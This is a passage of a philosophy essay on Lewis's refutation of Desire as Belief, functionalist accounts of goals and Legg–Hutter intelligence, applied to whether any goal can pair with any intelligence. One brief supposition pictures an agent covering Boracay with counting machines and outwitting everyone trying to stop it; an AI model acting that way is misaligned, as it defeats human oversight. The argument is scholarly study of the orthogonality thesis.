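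The Desire as Belief thesis holds that for every proposition A there is another proposition Å, pronounced "A-halo", such that V(A) = C(Å), where V measures how much a rational person desires a proposition and C measures how strongly she believes it. We can read Å as the proposition that A is good. If A is the proposition that the town builds a bridge, then according to the thesis she wants the bridge exactly as much as she believes that it would be good. This requires values to be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, as degrees of belief are.

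Lewis's refutation relies on two assumptions about learning. The first is the usual rule of Bayesian updating, on which a rational person's new credence in any proposition is her old credence in it given what she has learned. The second, now called Invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change how much she values A. Suppose she learns A, that the town is building the bridge. Her credence that the bridge is good becomes C(Å given A), and by the thesis this is now her value for A. By Invariance, her value for A has not changed. So the thesis requires that C(Å) = C(Å given A), whatever she believes.

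In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis showed that the required equality easily fails. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four combinations of A and Å. The table shows her credences at the start and after three different changes.

| Combination | Start | Move 0.1 from "neither" to "Å without A" | Learn that at least one is true | Learn that they are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
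| A and Å | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A without Å | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Å without A | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.33 |
| **C(Å)** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| **C(Å given A)** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At the start, C(Å) and C(Å given A) are both 0.5. Moving 0.1 from "neither" to "Å without A" raises C(Å) to 0.6. But C(Å given A) depends only on the two rows in which A is true, which have not changed, so it is still 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. Her value for the bridge would then have to be both 0.6 and 0.5. The last two columns, which follow examples in the later literature, show that she can reach the same contradiction by learning a single fact.

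Saying that desire only roughly matches belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large in either direction, as Hájek and Pettit explain. If we move 0.24 instead of 0.1, C(Å) rises to 0.74, and if we move 0.24 the other way, it falls to 0.26, while C(Å given A) stays at 0.5. A defender of the thesis could forbid such changes of mind, but then a rational person could learn almost nothing.

Lewis thought this result also counted against besires. Hájek and Pettit quote him as saying that talk of states with "a double role, being at once beliefs and desires" just redescribes the view he was refuting. This is doubtful, since besire theorists need not accept his equation for every degree of belief. They might claim only that anyone certain that A is good must fully want A. The refutation doesn't apply to that claim, because if C(Å) is 1 and C(A) is above 0, then C(Å given A) is also 1, so the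 two can't differ.

It is also doubtful that the thesis concerns whether beliefs and desires can exist without each other. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reads it as denying that a rational agent's beliefs and desires are distinct existences that can do so. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), argue that it is only a claim about what rationality requires. If it were about ordinary people, nobody would need a proof to refute it, because they plainly fail to want what they think good. Bradley and Stefánsson also quote Smith's remark that a Humean can accept that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together. If they are right, the thesis could be true even if any belief could occur without any given desire. Bradley and Stefánsson have the stronger case, at least as far as Hume's dictum is concerned, because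 the dictum does not imply that every possible agent is rational.

### Where the refutation may go wrong

Several philosophers accept Lewis's arithmetic but reject his conclusion. In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) divide each possible world into a factual part, such as all the physical facts, and an evaluative part, which covers what is good. Suppose a person's credence in each world is her credence in its factual part multiplied by her credence in its evaluative part. The starting column of the table has this form, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Learning any plain fact, such as that the town is building the bridge, then leaves her credence that the bridge is good at 0.5. The problem in the table arises when she learns something that mixes fact and value, such as that either the town is building the bridge or building it would be good.

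Bradley and List do not claim that we can always separate facts and values in this way. They think Invariance is no longer plausible when a person's credences connect the two. In their example, poor sprinters who are good high-jumpers prefer that athletic merit depend mainly on jumping. If they learned that they would sprint well, they might prefer the opposite.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance altogether. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Lewis used, we can think of the value of a proposition as how welcome the news of its truth would be. A trivial truth tells you nothing new, so its value stays fixed, usually at 0. Suppose that surviving the day is 20 units better than not surviving. If your credence in surviving is 0.5, the news that you will survive is worth 10 and the news that you won't is worth −10. If your credence is 0.9, they are worth 2 and −18. The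 difference is still 20, so you care about surviving as much as before, but the news that you will survive is less welcome because you already expected it.

Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a fully detailed possibility includes the truth about what is good, so we can value it without consulting our own opinions about goodness. If we suppose that pain is the only good and that everyone is about to suffer forever, we have to say that this would be good, even though we give that possibility almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument requires a possibility that includes a claim about its own goodness. We can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that there are such propositions. A defender of Desire as Belief can therefore reasonably refuse to assume Invariance.

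Campbell keeps Invariance but objects to treating A and Å as independent. Let H be the proposition that something good obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good, so Desire as Belief gives V(H) = 1 and, similarly, V(not-H) = 0. The value of a trivial truth is the average of these, weighted by credence, which is C(H). If we suppose that A is true, A has the same value as a trivial truth, and that value is C(H given A). By Invariance, A also had this value before we supposed it. Desire as Belief equates A's value with C(Å), so C(Å) = C(H given A). A person's credence that the bridge is good is therefore already conditional on A, and supposing A again does not change it.

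If we use H instead of Å in the rows of the table, moving 0.1 from "neither" to "H without A" raises C(H) to 0.6. But C(H given A) and C(Å) both remain at 0.5, so no contradiction arises. Campbell concludes that Lewis assumed something inconsistent with the view he was attacking.

This reply conflicts with Lewis's earlier work, which argued that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a conditional credence. Å would have to be such a proposition. Campbell points out that this would be a different argument against Desire as Belief and that the earlier results are controversial. His derivation also makes the value of a trivial truth equal to C(H), which changes as a person learns things, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson insist that it should not change. Lewis's critics therefore disagree about which step of his argument fails, and they can't all be right. But their dispute is reason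 enough not to rely on his proof to show that beliefs and desires are separate.

### What could replace Desire as Belief

Lewis did not try to refute the thesis that would matter most for free pairing, which he called Desire by Necessity. It holds that V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. On this view, a rational person wants the bridge as much as she expects something good to happen if the town builds it. Because C(G given A) is already conditional on A, learning A does not change it, so the argument of the table does not apply.

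Campbell explains that Desire by Necessity contradicts the Humean claims that a rational agent's beliefs do not settle its desires, and that equally rational agents with the same starting credences and the same evidence can still want different things. If G is the same for everyone, a rational agent can want above all to count sand only if it thinks that counting sand is the best way to bring about something good. Bostrom could still reply that his thesis concerns skill at means-ends reasoning, and that a brilliant planner might have irrational desires. But he cannot use Lewis's refutation against someone who thinks that a brilliant planner could not have irrational desires.

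Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that Desire by Necessity is consistent with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. As with Lewis's result, a defender can give up one of the other conditions instead.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things to an extent equal to their expected goodness. This is the same as Desire by Necessity if goodness has only two levels, but it also allows for degrees. Bradley and Stefánsson use an example to show why degrees matter. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and equally sure about saving both, but you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save Ann. Desire as Belief can't allow this, since your credence that it would be good to save both would have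 to be about twice your credence for Ann, and credences can't exceed 1. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than about 1/6. Expected goodness avoids the problem because saving one friend can have a goodness of 10 and saving two a goodness of 20, so you would want the second outcome twice as much.

Broome thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept his equation linking desire to expected goodness, and they can, because it does not specify what goodness is. If goodness is objective, then rational agents with the same beliefs should want the same things. If what is good for an agent depends on what satisfies that agent's considered desires, then a sand-counter can expect a great deal of goodness from counting sand. The equation is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to decide whether free pairing is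 true.

Hájek and Pettit make the dependence on the agent explicit. Lewis, as they read him, assigned each proposition A a single Å, which stays the same whoever is thinking about it and whatever they believe. They suggest that Å may vary with the agent's credences and values. When the agent's credences change, the proposition that counts as "A is good" can change too, so C(Å) need not rise to 0.6. (Campbell reads Lewis differently, as already allowing Å to vary from one agent to another, though not from one moment to the next.)

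Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy. If you value the bridge at 0.5, some proposition with a credence of 0.5 will match, perhaps that a fair coin will land heads. But that proposition has nothing to do with whether the bridge is good. Hájek and Pettit reply that some established ethical theories give the varying proposition real content. According to the subjectivism that G. E. Moore described, "this is good" means that the speaker approves of it. According to many consequentialists, the right act for you is the one that produces the most good on average, given your credences about its results. In each case, what "good" or "right" refers to depends on the person's state of mind.

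An old objection to subjectivism is that it removes disagreement. If I say the bridge is good and you say it isn't, I have reported my approval and you have reported your disapproval, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit answer that we may assume our minds work alike, so a difference in attitude suggests that one of us has gone wrong and gives us something to discuss. That assumption is plausible for human beings, but nobody has reason to make it about every possible agent.

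The indexical version preserves a close link between believing something good and wanting it. But on the subjectivist reading, a sand-counter who believes that counting sand is good believes only that it approves of counting sand. The link then requires agents to be somewhat accurate about themselves, but it doesn't rule out any goal. A necessary connection between evaluative beliefs and desires threatens the free pairing of goals and intelligence only if those beliefs are about a good that is the same for everyone.

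### One set of preferences, several descriptions

In decision theory, we usually work out a person's credences and values from her preferences. Hájek and Pettit point out that in Jeffrey's version, the same preferences fit many different pairs of functions equally well. Suppose someone prefers sunny weather to cloudy and cloudy to wet. Two descriptions of her might be these:

| Weather tomorrow | Credence (description 1) | Value (description 1) | Credence (description 2) | Value (description 2) |
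|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Cloudy | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wet | 0.4 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.33 |

To get the second description, we multiply each credence by 1 plus a quarter of the corresponding value, and divide the value by the same factor. For wet weather the factor is 0.75, so the credence goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and the value from −1 to −1.33. Her preference ranking of all combinations of these kinds of weather stays the same. For example, dry weather, whether sunny or cloudy, has a value of 0.67 in the first description and 0.57 in the second, and in both it ranks between sunny and cloudy. But in the first description she thinks sunny and wet weather are equally likely, while in the second she thinks sunny weather is more likely and minds wet weather more.

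Hájek and Pettit conclude that even if Desire as Belief were true, its truth would partly depend on our choice of description, much as water's freezing at 0 degrees depends on our choice of scale. The equation might hold for one pair of functions and fail for another that represents the same person just as well.

Whether beliefs and desires are distinct depends on what they are. If they are nothing more than a person's pattern of preferences, then her credence function and value function are two parts of one description of that pattern, and we have no reason to treat them as distinct things that Lewis's principle could recombine. But there may be further facts, such as how confident she feels, or which physical states play the causal roles that Lewis used to define belief and desire. In that case, of two descriptions that fit her preferences equally well, one may be correct and the other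 wrong, and her beliefs and desires may be distinct even though we can't tell from her preferences what they are. The mathematics is compatible with both views.

Much of what a person wants cannot vary independently of what she believes. If she comes to think rain is more likely, a picnic is worth less to her, even though she cares no less about staying dry. Bradley and List note that only the values of fully specific possibilities are independent of belief. These values are the closest thing in the theory to final goals, because how much she wants anything less specific depends partly on what she expects it to involve. Someone who thinks any goal can be paired with any level of intelligence should therefore settle for the claim that final goals are independent of belief, and doesn't need to claim this of all desires.

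### Believing and being able to work things out

Even if any belief could occur without any particular desire, we would still not know whether intelligence could, because intelligence is not a belief or a collection of beliefs. Two equally good planners may believe opposite things because they have seen different evidence. A retired navigator may remember that a route is safe after losing the ability to work out a new one.

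In *Desire as belief II*, Lewis describes reason as the faculty in charge of regulating belief, then reads Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions as saying that belief is the slave of desire. This doesn't undermine his own argument, which concerns beliefs. But a faculty that regulates beliefs is a capacity, and what is true of each belief need not be true of the capacity that produces it. Someone without curiosity could believe that Boracay has a certain number of grains of sand, because someone else might have told them. It doesn't follow that an agent without curiosity could have the ability to find such things out.

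The usual rule for updating beliefs gives some support to a defender of free pairing. A person's new credence in a proposition is her old credence in it given the evidence, and her values play no part in the rule. An agent that could follow it perfectly would learn the same things from the same evidence whatever it valued. But the rule doesn't cover which evidence to look for, or how a mind with limited time and memory should do the calculation. Sinhababu's hungry visitor notices the pie because of what he wants, and an agent's desires might guide its learning in the same way. To find out whether an agent that wants only to count sand could have the ability to learn and plan, we need to know what that ability consists of, and we can't get this from a list of the agent's credences and values.

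## Whether goals and capacities are defined together

Lewis held that a brain state counts as a belief or a desire because of its causal role, meaning its typical causes and effects. If he was right, we can't explain what a goal is without mentioning the states an agent uses to learn and plan, because a goal affects behaviour only together with them. The argument from recombination treats the goal and the capacity as separate things that we can take from different agents and combine. We need to know whether defining them together stops them from being separate.

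### States and the names they deserve

Lewis's *Reduction of Mind* (1994) begins with folk psychology, our shared understanding of how minds work. It covers how perception changes mental states and how these states change one another and lead to behaviour. Few people could state its principles, but everyone uses them, much as we use the grammar of our language. Each mental state with an everyday name has a typical causal role in folk psychology, and Lewis takes the name to mean whatever state typically occupies that role.

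Since each role involves other mental states, the definitions could be circular. Lewis avoids this by defining the states all at once, a method he takes from Frank Ramsey. He supposes that folk psychology has names for only three states, L, M and N. We describe a complex role for the three states together, including their effects on one another. M is then the second state in a triplet that fills this role.

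For example, a very crude folk psychology might hold that rain on the window typically causes the belief that it is raining, that this belief and the desire to stay dry together typically cause the intention to take an umbrella, and that this intention typically causes a hand to pick up an umbrella. If we replace the names of the three mental states with variables, we get the claim that there are states x, y and z such that rain on the window typically causes x, x and y together typically cause z, and z typically causes a hand to pick up an umbrella. This claim contains no mental words, and the desire to stay dry is whichever state is y. In such a definition, which Lewis calls a "package deal", nothing could be y unless other states were x and z.

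Lewis thought that patterns of brain activity fill these roles in human beings. In other creatures, patterns of charge on a silicon chip or the jangling of an enormous number of beer cans might fill them.

This seems to create a necessary connection between a desire and its effects, and Hume's dictum forbids necessary connections between distinct existences. Lewis replies that there is no such connection here, because "the necessity is verbal". The brain state that is in fact your desire to stay dry could have had quite different effects, but then we could not have correctly called it a desire to stay dry. Similarly, a widow could have existed without her spouse, but she would not have been a widow.

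Lewis's principle of recombination therefore applies to the occupants of the roles when we describe them by their intrinsic properties, but not when we describe them as goals or capacities, because those descriptions involve causes and effects. Lewis's examples are states, such as pain and belief, but an ability to plan is even more obviously defined by its role. An agent can plan only if its states change and combine in ways that tend to lead to success.

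The state that plays the role of wanting to count sand in a simple creature might not play that role if we transplanted it into a brilliant planner's brain, just as a planner might be unable to read another agent's store of goals. The transplanted state would then not make her want to count sand.

Lewis appeals to recombination in the same paper, but only to put whole creatures side by side in one world, not to move a goal from one creature into another. He argues that if different states fill the role of pain in different worlds, then different states could fill it within a single world, because "any possible kind of thing can coexist with any other". Human pain might be one state and Martian pain another, and he adds that there may soon be artificial intelligences whose states are unlike any in a human nervous system.

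Free pairing could still be false because of what words mean, just as the meaning of "bachelor" rules out married bachelors. If no state of a highly intelligent agent could correctly be called "wanting only to count sand", then no such agent could want only that, and Hume's dictum would still be true. But this would limit only how we could describe the agent's states. An agent could still cover Boracay with counting machines and outwit everyone who tried to stop it, even if we had to find another word for whatever was driving it.

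### Laws of nature and other members of the kind

A duplicate has the intrinsic properties of the original but may have a different causal role, because what causes what depends on the laws of nature. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis identifies the laws of a world with the regularities in the true description of it that best balances simplicity and informativeness. On this theory, the laws depend on what happens throughout the world, so no small part of it can determine them by itself.

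A woman plans with a part of her brain whose nerve cells send signals when charged particles cross their membranes. In a world with different laws, a duplicate of this part could have every particle in the same place, but the particles might never cross the membranes. No signal would then spread, and the duplicate would not plan. If her desires depend on the same kind of signal, a duplicate of her whole brain in that world would not want anything either.

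Even a duplicate of a full hour of her brain's activity might not be enough. The same cells would fire in the same order, but if such firings rarely led to anything elsewhere in that world, the order could be a coincidence, with no firing causing the next.

Lewis accepted that what a person thinks and wants is not entirely intrinsic. He says that two duplicates must have the same beliefs and desires if they live under the same laws and belong to the same kind. He sets aside differences that come only from their surroundings, such as which town a name they have both heard refers to. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, regards this as the most explicit and well-developed attempt to explain the content of thought by what is inside the thinker, yet Lewis still needs the conditions about laws and kind.

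A defender of free pairing can deal with the condition about laws by considering only worlds with laws like ours. But someone would still have to show that the planner and the transplanted state work together under those laws, and that doesn't follow from recombination.

The condition about kinds has the stranger result that a person might have a desire that doesn't play its usual role in him. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, illustrates this with a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this type. If the state didn't do its usual job in one defective calculator, we would still say that the calculator had that number in register 17 when it was in that state. Similarly, Lewis thinks a man might want to be famous because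 he is in the state that fills the role of this desire in most human beings, even though it doesn't fill that role in him.

This makes some pairings easy to obtain. Suppose a certain brain state typically makes members of a species count sand, and one brilliant member is in that state but it has no effect on her. On Lewis's view, she wants to count sand. But a desire that never influences what she does would fall under Bostrom's exception for motivations that are not integrated with an agent's decisions. Lewis also says that such cases can't be common, since a state that had no effect in most members of the species would not fill the role of that desire.

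An artificial agent might be the only one of its kind. Lewis says that if a person were unique, we would be right to look at that person alone, including how they would behave in other circumstances. So to find out what a unique agent wants, we have to look at what its own states typically do.

### Whole systems of belief and desire

Lewis doubted that folk psychology gives us any reason to expect that we could find a single goal, such as counting sand, somewhere in an agent and remove it without disturbing anything else. "The contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires", he wrote, and he left open whether that system divides into smaller pieces with content of their own.

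Lewis compares two ways of recording that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, two suburbs of Melbourne. If a sheet of paper is covered with sentences, we may be able to cut out one that gives this information and nothing more. If the sheet is a map, any piece that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy also shows something about their sizes, their shapes and the street between them. If minds represent the world as maps do, there may be no such thing as a single belief. People would have beliefs in the way they have the blues, which is plural in form but doesn't refer to things that can be counted.

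Desires might be like this too. Wanting to count the grains of sand on Boracay might be a feature of how an agent's whole system responds to beaches, numbers and interruptions. In that case, no part of the agent is the goal, and we can't duplicate the goal without duplicating much of the agent.

But this doesn't show that goals are never separate parts. According to Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis wrote in a letter that the total system no doubt splits into parts somehow, and that folk psychology is not a good guide to how. Some agents could have a removable store of goals, although Lewis's holism implies that its contents would be goals only because of how the rest of the system uses them.

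### How behaviour constrains what an agent wants

Elliott explains how Lewis assigned content to these systems. According to folk psychology, people act more or less sensibly given what they believe and want, and form more or less sensible beliefs given what they perceive. If beliefs and desires are whatever states fill the roles that folk psychology describes, then some rationality is part of what it is to have them. Philosophers call this constitutive rationality.

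Elliott compares the contents of beliefs and desires to the numbers on a temperature scale. We use numbers to keep track of how warm things are, although a warm bath does not represent the number 40. Similarly, we assign contents to an agent's states to keep track of their causes and effects. Principles of fit require the assignment to match those causes and effects. For example, if a state is an intention to raise one's hand, it should typically cause the hand to go up. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round.

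*New Work* tests how much these principles settle by using a simplified model in which an interpretation consists of a credence function and a value function. The credence function changes with evidence by the usual rule for updating beliefs. An interpretation fits if, after any possible course of evidence, the agent would perform an act with the highest expected value according to the two functions.

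Lewis showed that very different interpretations can fit an agent's behavior equally well. The table gives two interpretations of an agent that can press a button affecting a sealed warehouse but will never learn what is inside.

| What the agent does | What happens in the warehouse | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses | Fills with paperclips | 0.4 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
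| Presses | Stays empty | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Does not press | Fills with paperclips | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Does not press | Stays empty | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

On the first interpretation, pressing has an expected value of (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 8, and not pressing has an expected value of 2. The agent presses because it wants paperclips and thinks pressing will probably produce them. On the second interpretation, the expected values are also 8 and 2, but the agent wants the warehouse to stay empty and thinks pressing will probably keep it empty. We got the second interpretation by swapping the numbers between possibilities that the agent could never tell apart. The agent behaves the same way on both interpretations because the odd belief compensates for the odd desire.

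The model also shows that things defined together can still vary independently. Latitude and longitude belong to a single system of lines on the globe, but every latitude except those of the poles, where longitude is undefined, can go with every longitude. In Lewis's model, each choice of a credence function and a value function determines a pattern of behaviour, and an agent that behaved that way would fit the pair. The model describes perfect reasoners, so fit leaves every set of basic values open at the top level of intelligence. Whether anything physical could behave that way is a separate question.

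Fit does create exceptions at very low levels of intelligence. A door spring doesn't update beliefs or choose between means, so nothing about it justifies saying that it wants the door closed. If a simple machine that pushes sand into heaps has no states that vary with the number of grains, we have no grounds for saying that it wants to count them rather than just pile them up. Some goals therefore require certain capacities, which restricts what very simple agents can want but gives no reason to think that high intelligence excludes any goal.

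Lewis did not think that fit was enough. In 1974 he said that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but conflicting interpretations would show only that some constraints were still missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a more pessimistic tradition, going back to W. V. Quine, which holds that there can never be a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes. Lewis instead relied on principles of humanity, which favour interpretations that make an agent's attitudes reasonable for someone who has lived its life. These principles are the only part of his theory that might rule out a perfect reasoner having a particular goal.

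### Desires too strange to have

Lewis's writings differ on which desires we should hesitate to attribute to someone. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and wants. One constraint is that Karl's basic values should be the same as ours, but only approximately, because training can change what people value for its own sake. Lewis's example is that Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. The paper gives no example of a desire that nobody could have.

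In an example from *New Work*, we should presume that someone has a basic desire for a long life, rather than a desire for a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. The second desire is "gerrymandered", meaning that it lumps together outcomes with little in common.

Lewis's best-known example is a saucer of mud, which he took from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. In *Reduction of Mind*, he writes that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". The problem is wanting the mud for no further reason, since we would understand someone who wanted it for their skin. *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints* points to the same restriction in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. It also cites the 1974 paper, which states the general principle but doesn't include the mud example.

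Unlike the example of the person born on a Monday, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a goal with a simple content, "as many paperclips as possible", so an interpreter who avoids gerrymandered desires has no reason to avoid it. But wanting paperclips for no further reason, or wanting to count sand, is very much like wanting a saucer of mud. Lewis's principles therefore create a presumption against some of the best-known examples of the orthogonality thesis.

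Even if Lewis's restriction ruled out such desires entirely, it would not show that intelligence excludes them, because the restriction does not depend on intelligence and would apply to dim agents too. If no one could have paperclips as a final goal, premise 2 of the recombination argument would fail for that goal, and the goal could not be paired with any level of intelligence.

An opponent of free pairing needs a restriction on goals that tightens as intelligence increases. Lewis's principles might provide one, because what it is reasonable for an agent to want can depend on what the agent can understand. We accept that a dog may care about little besides one rubber ball, but a scholar who did would baffle us, though our bafflement wouldn't show that such a desire is impossible.

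Lewis also called these restrictions "presumptive". His example of how a presumption can fail, taken from Saul Kripke, is quaddition, an operation that gives the same answers as addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever a number exceeds a certain limit. When people do sums, what they have said and done so far may not show whether they are adding or quadding, but we should presume that they mean to add, because adding is more natural. Lewis says that a person could still intend to quadd, for example by explicitly deciding to do so in order to tease philosophers. Interpreting this person as intending to add would then fit poorly with what they said and thought, so we would drop the presumption.

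### A skilled maker of paperclips

Suppose an agent predicts and plans superbly, and everything it does increases the number of paperclips. An interpreter who cannot make sense of a basic desire for paperclips might say that the agent really wants to help people and believes that paperclips help them. We can test this by giving the agent a choice between making 100 paperclips and making 90 while visibly helping ten people. It makes the 100. If it is trying to help as many people as possible, it must expect the extra ten paperclips to help more than ten people out of sight.

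Next we let the agent choose between making 100 paperclips and making 99 while visibly helping a thousand people. It makes the 100 again, so if it wants to help people, it must now expect a single paperclip to help more than a thousand people. If we raise the number to a million and the agent still prefers the extra paperclip, we have to ascribe an even more extravagant belief to it. Alternatively, it wants paperclips and has ordinary beliefs about what they do.

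Fit with behaviour does not quite force an interpreter to ascribe the strange goal. As the warehouse example shows, the kindly interpretation can fit however high the number goes, if we ascribe odd enough beliefs and the supposed benefits stay hidden. But the principles of humanity apply to beliefs as well as desires. They count against ascribing the expectation that unobserved things are wildly different from observed ones, and the kindly interpretation requires this expectation alongside a skill at prediction that works everywhere else. We can avoid ascribing one strange desire only by ascribing strange beliefs that grow with every test, so the desire for paperclips is more reasonable to ascribe.

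This agrees with Elliott's view that the principles of fit matter most and that the principles of humanity serve mainly to break ties. Here, the principles of humanity break the tie in favour of the desire for paperclips. If the agent's makers trained it to do nothing but produce paperclips, this strange desire would be even easier to accept, because Lewis asks what is reasonable given the life an agent has lived. That reason would not apply to an agent that came into existence fully formed.

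Lewis's theory allows two other verdicts. Different compromises between the constraints might be equally good, leaving it indeterminate what the agent wants. He suggested the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But the thief's desires are confused because the thief's behaviour suggests conflicting aims, whereas everything the paperclip maker does suggests the same aim. Or nothing in the agent might come close enough to filling the roles, so that it has no beliefs or desires. This is hard to accept for an agent that learns from evidence and chooses effective means as reliably as this one does.

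Lewis did not require an agent with goals to be fully rational. He described folk psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality", which allows for people who overlook options, draw bad inferences and contradict themselves. Elliott calls it a myth about Lewis that the correct interpretation must make an agent as rational as possible. Lewis's view therefore counts against the argument that, if rationality is part of having goals, an agent of the highest intelligence must be fully rational and so would not care only about paperclips. The paperclip maker's learning and planning easily meet a near-enough standard. Its one fault is in what it ultimately wants, and Lewis admitted that he was stretching the word "rationality" to cover that.

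Lewis could also reply that a state need only fill its role typically. He allowed for a determined deceiver who always behaves as if his mental states were different, and for a completely paralysed person who has a rich mental life but no tendency to behave in any way. This reply helps less with the paperclip maker, because it covers unusual members of a kind whose other members are normal. If the agent is the only one of its kind, there are no normal members to compare it with, and the case for its desire has to rest on what its own states do.

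### Davidson's stronger holism

Donald Davidson, whose work prompted Lewis to write *Radical Interpretation*, demanded more of interpreters. He thought we can ascribe a belief or desire to a person only as part of a large, mostly rational pattern, and that most of the person's beliefs must be true. Lewis quotes him as saying that we should aim for a theory on which a person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by our own standards. Lewis thought it more charitable to expect mistakes from people who have had misleading evidence. Unlike Davidson, he also held that the contents we ascribe belong to an inner state that causes behaviour, and that facts about that state can make an interpretation correct.

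Davidson's view makes it harder to treat a goal as something we can move unchanged from one agent to another. To want to count sand, an agent must have many beliefs about what sand is, what counts as a grain and which number comes next. If we moved the state that fills the role of this desire into an agent with none of these beliefs, it would no longer be a desire to count sand. But an agent that is good at learning and planning could easily have such beliefs, so this dependence doesn't prevent a highly intelligent agent from wanting to count sand.

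Davidson and Lewis also disagreed about duplicates. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. He held that this creature would have no thoughts, because it would never have had contact with the things his own thoughts are about. Lewis replied that there must be a good sense in which a newly formed duplicate believes what the original does. If Davidson is right, an agent assembled from duplicates of other agents' parts would have no goals until it had lived for a while. A defender of free pairing could meet this objection by including a suitable past in the recombined world.

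If every agent with attitudes must be a lover of the good by our standards, then the paperclip maker has no attitudes. It is consistent, and nearly all its beliefs are true, but it doesn't care about anything that we think good in itself. However, Davidson's requirement applies to the whole pattern of an agent's attitudes, and most of this agent's desires are easy to understand. It wants steel, electricity, accurate measurements and protection from damage, as would anyone who had to make paperclips. The only desire we can't share is the one that explains all the others. An interpreter who refused to ascribe that desire to the agent would have to leave its desire for steel unexplained, or invent another purpose for the steel that its behaviour doesn't suggest.

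## Whether some reasoning capacities bring goals with them

According to Dung, opponents of the orthogonality thesis need to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. Showing that an ability requires some goal or other would not be enough, because the goal of counting sand might do as well as any. Whether particular goals are required may also depend on the ability. Someone can be good at finding means to her ends but know little about the subject, or know the subject thoroughly but never ask whether her ends are worth pursuing.

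### Means-end reasoning

The best-known formal definition of intelligence has a goal built into it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

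- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. A reward is a number from 0 to 1 that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
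- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so simple environments count most.
- Σ means that we add up the results, and Υ(π) is the total, the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it, because each agent would then have only one goal. Instead, they give every agent the goal of getting as much reward as possible. They describe this goal as fixed in a narrow sense but flexible in a broad one, since an environment can reward winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

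This is a problem for an agent with a different final goal. Suppose there were only four environments, each rewarding one activity. A reward-seeker learns which activity is rewarded and scores 0.8 in every environment. A brilliant sand-counter ignores the rewards and counts sand in every environment. A third agent acts at random.

| Rewarded activity | K | Weight | Reward-seeker | Sand-counter | Random agent |
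|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bricks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sorting shells | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Counting sand | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Adding numbers | 3 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | | **0.8** | **0.125** | **0.2** |

The sand-counter scores lower than the agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter give a similarly low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which seems fair because Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. But the sand-counter might be able to stack bricks and not care to, and the formula doesn't distinguish inability from indifference.

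If we defined intelligence by the formula, the highest level of intelligence could not be paired with every goal, because only agents that pursue rewards in nearly every environment could score highly. Such an agent would count grains of sand if counting were rewarded, but only as a means to the reward. However, this limit follows from how the formula scores agents, and it gives us no reason to think that skill at finding means depends on wanting rewards.

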